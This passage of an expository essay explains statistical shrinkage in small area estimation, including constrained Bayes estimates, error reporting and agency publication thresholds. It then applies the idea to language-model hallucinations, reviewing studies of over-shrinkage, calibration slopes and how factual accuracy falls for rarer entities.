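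Thomas Louis proposed a remedy in 1984, and Malay Ghosh extended it beyond the normal distribution in 1992. Their constrained Bayes estimates have the smallest expected squared error among all sets of estimates with the right average and the right spread. To get them, one takes the composite estimates and stretches their distances from their own average by a factor

a = √(1 + H₁/H₂)

where H₂ is the sum of the squared distances and H₁ is the extra spread that the true values should have because they are still uncertain. In the example with 1,000 counties H₁ and H₂ are equal, so a is about 1.41, and the weight on each county's own data rises from 0.5 to 0.71. The estimates then have a variance of 4, and about 23 counties come out above 20%.

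In this example, the constraint raises the expected squared error per county modestly, from 2 to 2.3, compared with 4 for the direct estimates. In counties where D = 36, the error rises from 3.6 to 5.5, still far below the direct estimates' 36. When noise is equal across counties, the constrained estimates always have less than twice the error of the composites.

The constrained estimates put the right number of counties above 20%, but only about a third of those 23 really are above it. Stretching also leaves the ranking unchanged, since it multiplies every county's distance from the average by the same number. When reliability varies, it can move well-measured counties too far. If half the counties have a weight of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, a is again 1.41, which raises the larger weight to 1.27. A well-measured county then ends up further from the average than its own survey estimate,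 to make up for spread that is missing elsewhere. Ordinary composites are therefore better for estimating a single county, although constrained estimates are better for describing the whole set.

### Reporting the error for each area

An agency that publishes a composite estimate also has to say how accurate it is. Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, give the usual approximation to its mean squared error, which adds three terms:

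MSE ≈ g₁ + g₂ + g₃

Here g₁ = AD/(A + D), or w × D, is the error that would remain if the model's parameters were known. The other terms account for the error in estimating the regression (g₂) and the variance A (g₃). For the county with the larger sample, g₁ is 2, so the typical error is 1.4 points instead of the survey's 2. For the county with the smaller sample, g₁ is 3.6, so the typical error is 1.9 points instead of 6.

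The added terms are often small. *Accounting for Uncertainty About Variances in Small Area Estimation*, a Census Bureau paper, describes a model of child poverty with 51 areas (the states and the District of Columbia) and four regression coefficients. If A and D were both 4 in every state, an exact formula from Datta and Ghosh gives an average squared error of 2.24, compared with 2 if the parameters were known. Ignoring the extra terms would make the estimates look only slightly too accurate. The difference grows when there are fewer areas. *Mean Squared Prediction Error Estimators of EBLUP of a Small Area Mean* (2024) calls it challenging to estimate the squared error accurately, even though the estimate for each area is easy to compute.

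A more serious problem is that g₁ averages over area effects. It gives the typical error for areas with a given sample size, but some of those areas are much less typical than others.

In a college town, thousands of students have almost no income of their own but appear on their parents' tax returns in other places, so a prediction from tax data misses them. In this invented example, the regression predicts 16% poverty and the truth is 28%. The survey also gives 28%, but its standard error is 6 points, so its weight is 0.1 and the composite estimate is 17.2%. The agency would report a typical error of 1.9 points and a 95% interval from about 13.5% to 20.9%. The estimate is almost 11 points too low, and it would not rise much without more survey respondents. Fay and Herriot's limit would have raised it to 22%, the lowest figure within one standard error of the survey result.

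The error formula for a single river also shows how unusual an area has to be before shrinkage hurts it. For an area with effect v, the composite has a smaller expected squared error than the direct estimate as long as

v² < 2A + D

With A = 4 and D = 36, the limit is about 6.6 points, and the college town's 12 is well over it. *Two local diagnostics to evaluate the efficiency of the empirical best predictor*, published by Statistics Canada, turns this into a check. It finds the range of area effects for which the composite beats the direct estimate, then assesses whether the area's own effect plausibly lies in that range. But the evidence about v comes from the same poor sample. In the college town, the survey estimate of v is 12 points, give or take 6, so a value below 6.6 is quite plausible. The check will be most informative in areas with decent samples, where shrinkage is mild anyway.

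Unusual areas can also distort the estimates for other areas. *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (2015) warns that one or more large outliers can inflate the estimate of A until practically no area's estimate shrinks. If one county in fifty differs from its prediction by 30 points and the others are as before, A rises from 4 to about 22. In a county with D = 36, the weight on the direct estimate then rises from 0.1 to 0.38, so the final estimate follows the noise in a tiny sample much more closely than it should.

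Bhadra and Polson trace both problems to the normal distribution of area effects, much as Pericchi and Perez did for Clemente. They instead use the horseshoe, another heavy-tailed prior that gives each area its own scale for how far it may lie from the prediction. Most estimates still shrink strongly toward the prediction, but when the gap r between survey and prediction is very large, the estimate moves only about 2D/r from the survey figure. With D = 4 and a gap of 12 points, that is less than one point, whereas the normal model with A = 4 moves the estimate by 6. The horseshoe helps little for the actual college town, where D = 36, because the gap is only two standard errors and so is weak evidence that the town differs from its prediction.

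Many health agencies instead pull each area's estimate toward those of its geographic neighbours. Bhadra and Polson compared the two approaches on lip cancer rates in Scottish districts, where neighbouring districts tend to be similar. When they hid some districts and predicted their rates from the rest, smoothing across neighbours did best. But the horseshoe identified districts with exceptionally high or low rates that the smoothing had suppressed. So the best method for predicting an unseen district can still be poor at finding the districts that most need attention.

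### Publishing, flagging and withholding

Agencies don't publish every number they can calculate. The rules mostly concern direct estimates and vary a lot.

In 2017, the US National Center for Health Statistics adopted its current standards for publishing percentages. It withholds any percentage based on fewer than 30 people, after adjusting the count for the survey's design, and any with a 95% confidence interval at least 30 percentage points wide. Of the remaining percentages, it publishes those with intervals at most 5 points wide. For widths in between, it withholds the percentage if the interval is wider than 130% of the estimate.

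The Census Bureau tests the reliability of whole tables in its American Community Survey, the large household survey that replaced the census's long questionnaire. It publishes standard one-year tables only for areas with at least 65,000 people. For each area, it calculates the coefficient of variation (the standard error divided by the estimate) of every figure in a table, and withholds the table if the median is above 61%. At that level, more than half of the figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero at 90% confidence. A shorter table with merged categories may still pass. Tables that pool five years of responses cover areas as small as neighbourhoods and are exempt from this test, so users have to check the margins of error themselves.

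Many Statistics Canada surveys have long used a three-grade scale based on an estimate's coefficient of variation. Estimates with a coefficient of up to 16.5% need no warning. The agency marks those from 16.6% to 33.3% with an E, for "use with caution", and replaces those above 33.3% with an F. Thresholds vary between surveys.

In the earlier example, a small sample put a county's poverty rate at 20% with a standard error of 6 points. That estimate has a coefficient of variation of 30%, so it would get an E in Canada and would not count against a table at the Census Bureau. Its 95% interval is about 24 points wide, or 118% of the estimate, so the National Center for Health Statistics would publish it without a flag. If the estimate were 16% with the same standard error, the interval would be 147% of the estimate and the Center would withhold it. All these cut-offs are conventions about how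 much noise readers should accept.

Shrinkage lets an agency get under such a cut-off without more interviews. The composite estimate for the same county is 16.4% with a reported error of 1.9 points, a coefficient of variation of about 12%, which would need no warning on the Canadian scale. For most counties, the composite estimate is also more accurate. But the college town's composite estimate of 17.2%, with a coefficient of 11%, would also need no warning, although it is much further from the truth than the direct survey estimate. The direct estimate would have carried a warning because its coefficient was 21%. A rule based on reported error can detect noisy estimates, but not an estimate that is precise only because the model assumes the area is ordinary.

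Agencies nevertheless rely on models more than they used to. Statistics Canada's small area estimation system includes the Fay–Herriot model as a standard option, and Bhadra and Polson describe smoothing across neighbours as the default for health estimates below the national level in 2026. The Census Bureau's poverty program now uses one-year responses from the American Community Survey, even from counties too small for the Bureau to publish their one-year tables, and combines them with tax and food-assistance records.

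The details of such a program can exclude unusual places. Slud (2003), in *Assessing Fit of SAIPE Models to Census and CPS County Child-Poverty Rates*, examined an earlier SAIPE model that predicted the logarithm of the number of poor children in each county. Zero has no logarithm, so the Census Bureau dropped every sampled county where the survey had found no poor children. Some of those counties just had tiny samples, but others probably had very little child poverty, and the model was fitted without them.

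The program publishes poverty estimates for nearly every county in the country, with a 90% confidence interval for each. It also publishes estimates for school districts, many of which are much smaller than a county, but without intervals.

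## What would over-shrinkage look like in a model's answers?

When a statistical agency shrinks its estimate of a county's poverty rate, an analyst calculates how much weight to give the county's own survey, and other people can check that number. A language model doesn't calculate such a weight for an obscure river or composer, so researchers have to infer it from the model's answers. They can easily get it wrong, because even the right amount of shrinkage makes estimates look too typical.

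### From rivers to language models

Each part of the river example has a rough counterpart in a language model:

| River estimate | Language model |
|---|---|
| Lengths of the region's rivers (category prior) | The probabilities the model would give each answer for an unfamiliar entity of that kind |
| The reported length (direct evidence) | The trace that a few mentions of the entity left in the model's parameters |
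| The error in the report (noise) | Mistakes in the text, mix-ups between similar names, imperfect learning |
| The weight w | How far the answer moves from the typical value toward the individual one |

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) comes closest to finding such parts inside a model. It traces how models complete sentences of the form "(person) plays the sport of", and finds that the answer is a sum of contributions from separate components. Some components respond to the person and promote anything the model associates with that person, relevant or not. Others respond to the words "plays the sport of" and promote many sports. The sum looks a bit like direct evidence plus a category prior. But a name can also suggest a category, so the components that respond to the person may carry both direct and indirect evidence.

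Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, can learn to shrink. *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers* (2025) trained them to do empirical Bayes estimation on count data, which they learned to do by a different method from two classical estimators. *Universal priors* (2026) proves that a network trained this way does almost as well as if it knew the true prior, provided it closely approximates a particular Bayesian estimator. But training on estimation problems is very different from training on text. In *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) treat a language model's answers as draws from a Bayesian calculation, and acknowledge that they have to assume this. The assumption sometimes fails. A Bayesian forecast should not drift, on average, when the forecaster adds their own simulated observations, because these contain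 no new information. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes tests in which language models' forecasts did drift.

The weight is therefore only a summary of a model's behavior, but researchers can still measure it. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine models simple estimation tasks, such as judging the ratio between the lengths of two lines. One model, Llama-4 Maverick, shifted its estimates toward the middle of the range, as people do. Ma and colleagues don't treat this shift as sufficient evidence of Bayesian weighting, because a model that drifted toward any fixed value would show it too. They also checked whether the weight on the prior rose when they blurred the images, as it should when the evidence gets worse. More accurate models were generally more Bayesian, with one exception. However, all the evidence was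 in the prompt, so the experiment does not show how models weigh what they learned in training.

### Spread and slope

Suppose two models have learned about many rivers in the same region. One has evidence as poor as the traveller's guess and correctly uses a weight of 0.2. The other has evidence as good as the survey but uses a weight of only 0.4 when it should use 0.8. Both models' estimates have a standard deviation of about 18 km, compared with 40 km for the true lengths, even though the first model is doing as well as anyone could with its evidence and the second is over-shrinking badly.

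What separates them is the slope of a regression of the true lengths on the estimates:

slope = cov(truth, estimate) / var(estimate)

Write w_right for the weight the evidence deserves and w_used for the weight the model gives it. The estimate is M + w_used(z − M), and the noise in z is unrelated to the true length. The covariance is therefore w_used × A, and the variance of the estimates is w_used² × (A + s²). Dividing one by the other gives

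slope = A / (w_used × (A + s²)) = w_right / w_used

A slope of 1 means the right amount of shrinkage, above 1 means too much, and below 1 means too little. The model with poor evidence has a slope of 0.2/0.2 = 1. The over-shrinking model has a slope of 0.8/0.4 = 2. If its evidence indicates that a river is 180 km long, it answers 132 km, but rivers with that answer are 164 km long on average, which is twice as far from the regional average as the model's answer is.

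The same thing happens in real data on baseball players. The James–Stein estimates in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* have only about two fifths of the spread of the players' later averages, yet regressing the later averages on the estimates gives a slope of about 0.9, compared with about 0.2 for the raw early averages. With 18 players, the 0.9 slope has a standard error of about 0.6, so a test on a language model would need many more than 18 entities.

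Doctors already use a version of this test. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, recommend checking the slope of any model that predicts patients' risks, and also its intercept, which measures whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall. When researchers tried one model of coronary artery disease on patients in Innsbruck, its slope was 0.63, so its predictions were too extreme. Its intercept was −1.04, so the predictions were also too high overall.

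Animal breeders regress true genetic merit on estimated merit for the same reason. Legarra and Reverter (2018), in *Semi-parametric estimates of population accuracy and bias of predictions of breeding values*, warn that the expected slope falls below 1 when the test animals are few or closely related, even if the estimates are sound. A test on a few similar entities might miss mild over-shrinkage for a similar reason.

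A model's answers about surprising facts can be too ordinary even when it shrinks its estimates by the right amount, so this pattern alone does not show over-shrinkage. Among rivers that really are 180 km long, for example, perfectly shrunken estimates based on survey-quality evidence average 164 km. The comparison groups rivers by true length, so the relevant slope is that of estimate on truth, which is w and is below 1 whenever there is noise.

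The comparison also has to stay within one category. A model that gave every river its region's average would have a slope of exactly 1 across regions, despite using no direct evidence. Within a region, its answers would not vary, so there would be no slope to calculate.

### A case where spread misleads

A digital twin is a language model given a lot of information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 survey questions and compared them with the same people on 164 new outcomes. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of these outcomes. Peng and colleagues concluded that the twins' answers were "overly 'shrunk'" toward those of the underlying model, and proposed matching the spread of human answers as a benchmark for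 progress.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed most of these data in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. The spread of the twins' answers was typically 63% of the human spread, and the correlation between predicted and actual deviations from the average answer was about 0.21. Dividing the correlation by the ratio of the spreads gives the slope of actual on predicted deviations, which was roughly 0.21/0.63, or 0.3. If a twin's answer was three points above average, the person's own answer tended to be only about one point above. The twins' answers varied too much given how little they captured about individuals.

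Training the model further on people's earlier answers raised the spread to 93% of the human level, nearly meeting the proposed benchmark. But the part of the prediction that captured how a particular person answers a particular question fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance. Randomly swapping the twins' answers between people would also leave the spread unchanged.

A low slope also does not mean the twins used their evidence well, because a model can miss useful evidence and overreact to noise at the same time. An ordinary statistical regression on the same personal records explained 9.0% of the variance in deviations, compared with 4.4% for the best twins, though the regression had the advantage of also learning from other participants' answers to each question.

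A model's internal activity can reveal information that its answers leave out. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, asked models for statistics on US counties. The written answers they plotted clustered on a few values, except those for population. A simple linear formula applied to the model's internal activity ranked counties better than the written answers did, especially on less common statistics. Some of this information may be indirect, since internal activity could show that a county is poor and rural without containing its mortgage arrears rate. Rankings also can't measure over-shrinkage directly, because shrinking every county's estimate toward the average by the same fraction leaves their order unchanged.

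### When the answer is not a number

For an attribute like birthplace, shrinkage happens in the probabilities, because there is no answer partway between Italy and Argentina. The model then has to turn those probabilities into one answer, and different ways of doing so can produce very different errors.

Suppose 60% of a category has value X, four other values have 10% each, and a model has learned these frequencies but nothing about the individual. If it always answers with the most common value, it is right 60% of the time and wrong about every exception, and all its errors are X. If it samples its answers at random with these probabilities, it is right 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40% of the time. Its answers have the same spread as the category, it gets a tenth of the exceptions right, and only 40% of its errors are X. What the model has learned is the same in both cases, so a concentration of errors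 on the most common value may only reflect how it selects answers.

Models may also favour a common answer more than the training text would suggest. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in categories such as reptiles and gemstones. On average, the most common answer made up 63% of responses. If the models had drawn answers in proportion to how often the words occur in text, its share would have been 12%. These questions aren't about a particular entity, so this concentration doesn't come from neglecting direct evidence about one.

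Suppose the training text also contains a mention that favours one of the rarer values, Y, by 20 to 1 over each alternative. Multiplying Y's 10% by 20 gives 200, against 60 for X and 30 for the other three values together, so Y should have a probability of 200/290, or 69%. If the model counts the evidence at half strength, it multiplies by the square root of 20, about 4.5, instead. Y then gets only 45 against X's 60, and the model's best guess is X. Giving the evidence too little weight would shift a numerical estimate gradually, but here it changes the answer from Y to X. Evidence for Y weaker than 6 to 1 should not change the best guess, so a model can be right to answer X even when a vague mention points to Y.

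The slope test still works if it uses log odds, the logarithm of the odds of one value against another. If a model gives evidence half the weight it should, the log odds move only half as far from the prior as they should, so the slope is again 2. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) measures slopes this way in simulated patients whose true risks are known. For a language model, the test requires the probabilities behind the answer, which researchers can read directly from an open model or estimate by asking the same question many times.

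### Three faults behind one false sentence

Suppose a model states that a man with an Italian name was born in Italy, when he was born in Argentina. If the training text gave his birthplace several times, the model put too little weight on direct evidence. If the text didn't mention his birthplace but described his childhood football club in Buenos Aires, the model used the wrong reference class, comparing him with everyone who has an Italian name instead of with people who grew up in Argentina. If the text contained only his name, Italy was a sound guess, and the model's error was stating it as fact.

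In numerical data, a wrong reference class often shows up in the intercept. If the geographer mistakenly used an average of 60 km instead of 100 km, with a weight of 0.8, every estimate would be 8 km too low but the slope would still be 1. A wrong reference class can also cause over-shrinkage if its members are too alike, because this makes A look smaller than it is and so lowers the weight. A sound guess stated as fact affects neither slope nor intercept, and shows up only as poor calibration.

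When a model has no direct evidence about an entity, the right weight on such evidence is zero, so any fault must lie in the reference class or in the confidence. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, tested this by asking four models about invented entities. Models placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States and the invented star Bolo-03459 in the constellation Scorpius. Lu and colleagues counted every specific answer as a hallucination, which is fair, because the models should have declined. But they had also told the models to answer "with a single short phrase", which left little room for "probably the United States". These errors can't be over-shrinkage, which can only be tested with entities that the training text mentions at least a few times.

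### What the other explanations predict

Errors can come from confusion with a neighbour, arbitrary guessing or failed recall, but also from a strong association that overrides facts the model knows. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gave models a biography that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, depending on the model and its settings, and many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. This resembles a prior outweighing evidence, but the prior can be a topic's association with one famous person, such as relativity with Einstein, rather than what is typical of physicists.

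| Explanation | Typical wrong answer | What should happen on further testing |
|---|---|---|
| Over-shrinkage | A common value for the category | Answers lie too close to the category for the evidence available, giving a slope above 1 |
| Confusion with a neighbour | Something true of one particular other entity, even if unusual for the category | Details that tell the two apart correct the error |
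| Arbitrary guess | No consistent value | Answers change when someone repeats the question, and the slope is near zero |
| Failed recall | Anything, including a common value | A better cue or time to reason brings back the fact |
| Overriding association | Whatever has the strongest link to words in the question | The model gets the separate facts right but combines them wrongly |

Failed recall is the hardest to tell from over-shrinkage. A model that can't retrieve a stored birthplace may fall back on what is typical of the category and give the same answer as a model that over-shrinks. Comparing the entity with an invented one of the same kind can help separate the two. If the model over-shrinks, the true answer should already be more probable for the real entity than for the invented one, but not probable enough. If recall has failed completely, the two probabilities should be about equal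 until a better cue lets the model retrieve the fact.

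## How does accuracy fall as entities become rarer?

The over-shrinkage hypothesis is about errors on rare entities, so it matters how much more often models make errors on rare entities than on common ones. Researchers have measured this since 2022 and nearly always find that accuracy falls with rarity. The apparent steepness of the fall depends a lot on how they measure rarity and on whether a model guesses or abstains when it lacks the answer.

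### The first measurements

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models answer a question more accurately when more of their training documents mention both its subject and its answer. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the trivia questions that had about ten such documents, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

These counts are rough. When people read 300 of the relevant documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so ten documents might state the fact three or four times. Counting documents that mention both the subject and the answer still predicted accuracy better than counting those that mention the subject. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of documents mentioning the subject no longer predicted accuracy. A text can mention a composer often but rarely give his birthplace,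 which leaves the model little direct evidence of it. Gottesman and colleagues later found that the number of passages containing both subject and answer similarly tracked their models' performance better than page views did.

People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but the deletion made little difference on those that had had only a few, where both models did badly. The first model's correct answers to this second group probably came mostly from other text, as one would expect if it was guessing from indirect evidence.

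They also extrapolated from the BLOOM models that a model would need 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times more than BLOOM-176B has, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, because Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 store many rare facts, though the models don't always recall them.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views instead of document counts. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from facts in the public database Wikidata, using question templates for 16 kinds of attribute. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it answered 19% correctly, only slightly more than GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, which answered 15% and 16%.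 Nearly all the improvement in larger models was on questions about popular subjects.

For some attributes, though, accuracy did not fall. Models were good at naming the country a subject is in, even when the subject was obscure. Mallen and colleagues suspect that models guess such answers from the subject's name. They also noticed that when an attribute has few possible values, models often give the most common one, such as red for a colour. Accuracy that stays flat as popularity falls can therefore mean that models are answering from what is typical of the category rather than recalling the fact.

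### Wrong answers and missing answers

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) told models to reply "unsure" when not confident and counted those replies separately from wrong answers, which the earlier studies had not done. Their 18,171 questions cover films, books, academic research and general knowledge. They ranked the entities of each type by popularity and cut the list into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity, so the tail holds far more entities than the head. When films are ranked by votes on the film site IMDb, the head contains 767 films and the tail 7.5 million, more than 99.9% of all the films.

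| | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong | GPT-4 no answer | Llama 2 right | Llama 2 wrong | Llama 2 no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% |
| Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% |
| Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 both gave fewer correct answers as entities became rarer. GPT-4 also gave fewer wrong answers, because it abstained more often. When it did answer, it was right 63% of the time for the most common entities and 54% for the rarest. Llama 2 abstained about equally often at every level of rarity, so its wrong answers increased, and the share of its answers that were right fell from 35% to 14%. A drop in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model makes more false statements about rare entities.

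### A formula for the decline

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tried to predict recall from a model's size and a topic's frequency. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of the 8,913 references the models returned. Each reference's score, from 0 to 1, was multiplied by a rating of its relevance to the topic. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service. The others compared its verdicts with human ratings, excluding his, and found that it never passed a fabricated reference as real.

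The main analysis used 16 dense models, meaning models that use all of their parameters for every token. Their average scores follow

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic, as a stand-in for its frequency in training text. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0, steep in the middle and flat again near 1. The formula gives these scores:

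| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Based on the ratio of the size and frequency coefficients, a model needs about twice as many parameters to get the same score on a topic with a tenth as many works.

Model size and frequency together explain 60% of the variance in scores, 42% from size and another 18% from frequency. Within a single model family, they explain 74 to 94%, but each of those fits uses only three to six models. Differences in training account for much of the rest. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.32, while the Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.05 with its reasoning mode off.

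Smith and colleagues explain the curve as a ratio of signal to noise. A network has to represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. Reading out one concept therefore picks up some interference from the others. If the representations point in nearly random directions in a space of N dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a larger network has less noise. Concepts that occur more often in the training text have a stronger signal, and the model recalls a concept when its signal rises above the noise. If signal strength is a power of frequency, and N is a power of the number of parameters, the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is a weighted sum of log frequency and log parameter count, as in the formula. The sigmoid conveniently keeps scores between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues say that their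 data fit this account but don't rule out others.

They also report results for individual papers rather than topics. The papers that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models recall rarer entities, as the account predicts.

The smallest models mostly filled in templates. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters produced nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and Smith appeared in every topic.

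DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best open model in the study, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout. (The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion.) But some of the gap between topics may be unrelated to memory, because a model can pick the ten most famous of more than a million works on climate change, while there are only 32 works on rural school dropout to choose from.

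### Rivers, disasters and cars

Most people who ask about an obscure river want a description, not a one-word answer. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had three language models describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. Like Sun and colleagues, they divided each class into three tiers of equal total popularity, which they measured by page views in 2024. The 81 most popular rivers, 0.2% of those with an English Wikipedia page, received a third of all river page views.

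An automated checker split each description into 25 to 35 separate claims and looked for support in the entity's Wikipedia page. Factual precision is the share of claims that it found support for:

| | Popular | Middle | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, disasters | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5, cars | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B, rivers | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
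| Llama 3 8B, disasters | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B, cars | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The third model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, scored about the same as Llama. So GPT-5 did about as well on rare rivers as these small models did on rivers of medium popularity. GPT-5's descriptions of rare entities were only slightly shorter than those of popular ones, with about 27 claims for a rare river and 30 for a popular one.

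Braslavski and colleagues also compared the river lengths in these descriptions with the lengths in Wikidata. The table gives the typical error, with the mean percentage error in brackets:

| | Popular | Middle | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51 km (10%) | 67 km (4%) | 99 km (17%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 84 km (7%) | 216 km (11%) | 223 km (63%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 km (3%) | 143 km (21%) | 256 km (80%) |

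Rare rivers are generally shorter, yet the errors on them are larger even in kilometres. Percentage errors are less reliable because one faulty reference value can distort the average. For example, Wikidata listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long when Wikipedia listed it as 156. GPT-5 gave a usable length for only 420 rare rivers, compared with 507 for Qwen, so it seems to have left out some lengths that the weaker model filled in.

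Texts about rare disasters and rivers also used fewer distinct words than equally long texts about popular ones, though there was almost no difference for cars. This fits the idea that models fall back on stock descriptions when they have little information about a particular entity. But rare rivers may also be more alike than popular ones, in which case accurate descriptions of them would be repetitive too.

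### Newer models

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable breakdown for the leading models of late 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of hard factual recall, but the published ranking does not separate popular subjects from rare ones. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) does divide public figures by page views, and finds that Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised the least-viewed third about as reliably as the rest. Even that third consists of well-known people, so the result shows only that the decline now starts at a lower level of fame.

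*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) provides the best evidence on how much model size helps as facts become more obscure. It sorts questions into seven tiers of obscurity and fits accuracy against size for 93 models. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 7 percentage points of accuracy on the easiest tier, 30 on the fourth, 8 on the sixth and 2 on the seventh. Larger models therefore gain little on facts that nearly all models know or that nearly none do, and a lot on facts in between, a pattern that Smith and colleagues' sigmoid also implies. The leading models reach 22 to 28% on the seventh tier, partly because of lucky guesses and a few questions that were too easy for that tier.

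An entity's popularity matters less when a question needs reasoning as well as recall. In *CommonWhy*, Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026) asked models questions such as why a certain politician would not need a visa to attend a football match in London. They used the same patterns of reasoning to build the questions about popular and rare entities. All five models tested did a little worse on the rare half. GPT-5.1 explained 60.5% correctly for popular entities and 57.1% for rare ones, while OpenAI's o3 scored 68.5% and 67.9%.

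In *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026), GPT-5.4's precision was higher for the least popular entities (0.69) than for the most popular (0.62). Its recall, the share of known facts that it listed, fell from 0.47 for the most popular entities to 0.34 for the least. DeepSeek V3.2 got worse on both measures. *Beyond Questions* asked models to list every fact they knew about an entity, but to list fewer for obscure subjects and none for unknown ones. It measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about the entity. As with GPT-4 in *Head-to-Tail*, a model that says less about rare entities can avoid making more false statements about them. Even the least popular group wasn't very obscure, since every entity had at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of 2,000 characters or more.

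### What else changes with rarity

Popularity is hard to measure, and this probably makes the decline look gentler than it is. If a proxy for popularity puts some well-documented entities in the rare group and some poorly documented ones in the popular group, the measured difference in accuracy between the groups shrinks. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares three proxies, which are page views, mentions in a sample of Wikipedia text, and the number of facts in a database that point to an entity. The rank correlations between them were only 0.24 to 0.35. For example, the sports broadcaster ESPN had at least 15 facts pointing to it but appeared once in the text sample.

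Page views also agree poorly across languages. For the natural disasters in RIDIC, views of the English and Chinese pages had a correlation of 0.16. Page views can also reflect interest that arose after a model was trained. RIDIC's middle tier includes the Spanish floods of October 2024, which happened six months after the release of Llama 3. To avoid this, Mozafari and colleagues counted only views up to when their model's training text ended.

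A proxy for an entity's rarity can come from the model itself. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measures the probability that each of 22 models assigns to an entity's name, and reports an average rank correlation of 0.70 between that probability and page views. This supports using page views as a rough guide. But a name can be probable because its parts are common, so "John Smith" would get a high probability whichever John Smith the question was about.

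Shared names have the opposite effect, making the decline look steeper than it is. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and more than 3,000 river names in RIDIC's source list belong to more than one river. If a question about an obscure river gives only a shared name, a model that answers about the famous river is marked wrong, even though it might have answered correctly about the obscure one. Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026), in *LongTailQA*, found that 8 to 30% of the questions about rare entities in PopQA and two similar sets use a name that several entities share. Adding details to identify the right entity raised accuracy by up to 24.7%. Earlier studies therefore counted some errors caused by ambiguous questions as ignorance about rare entities.

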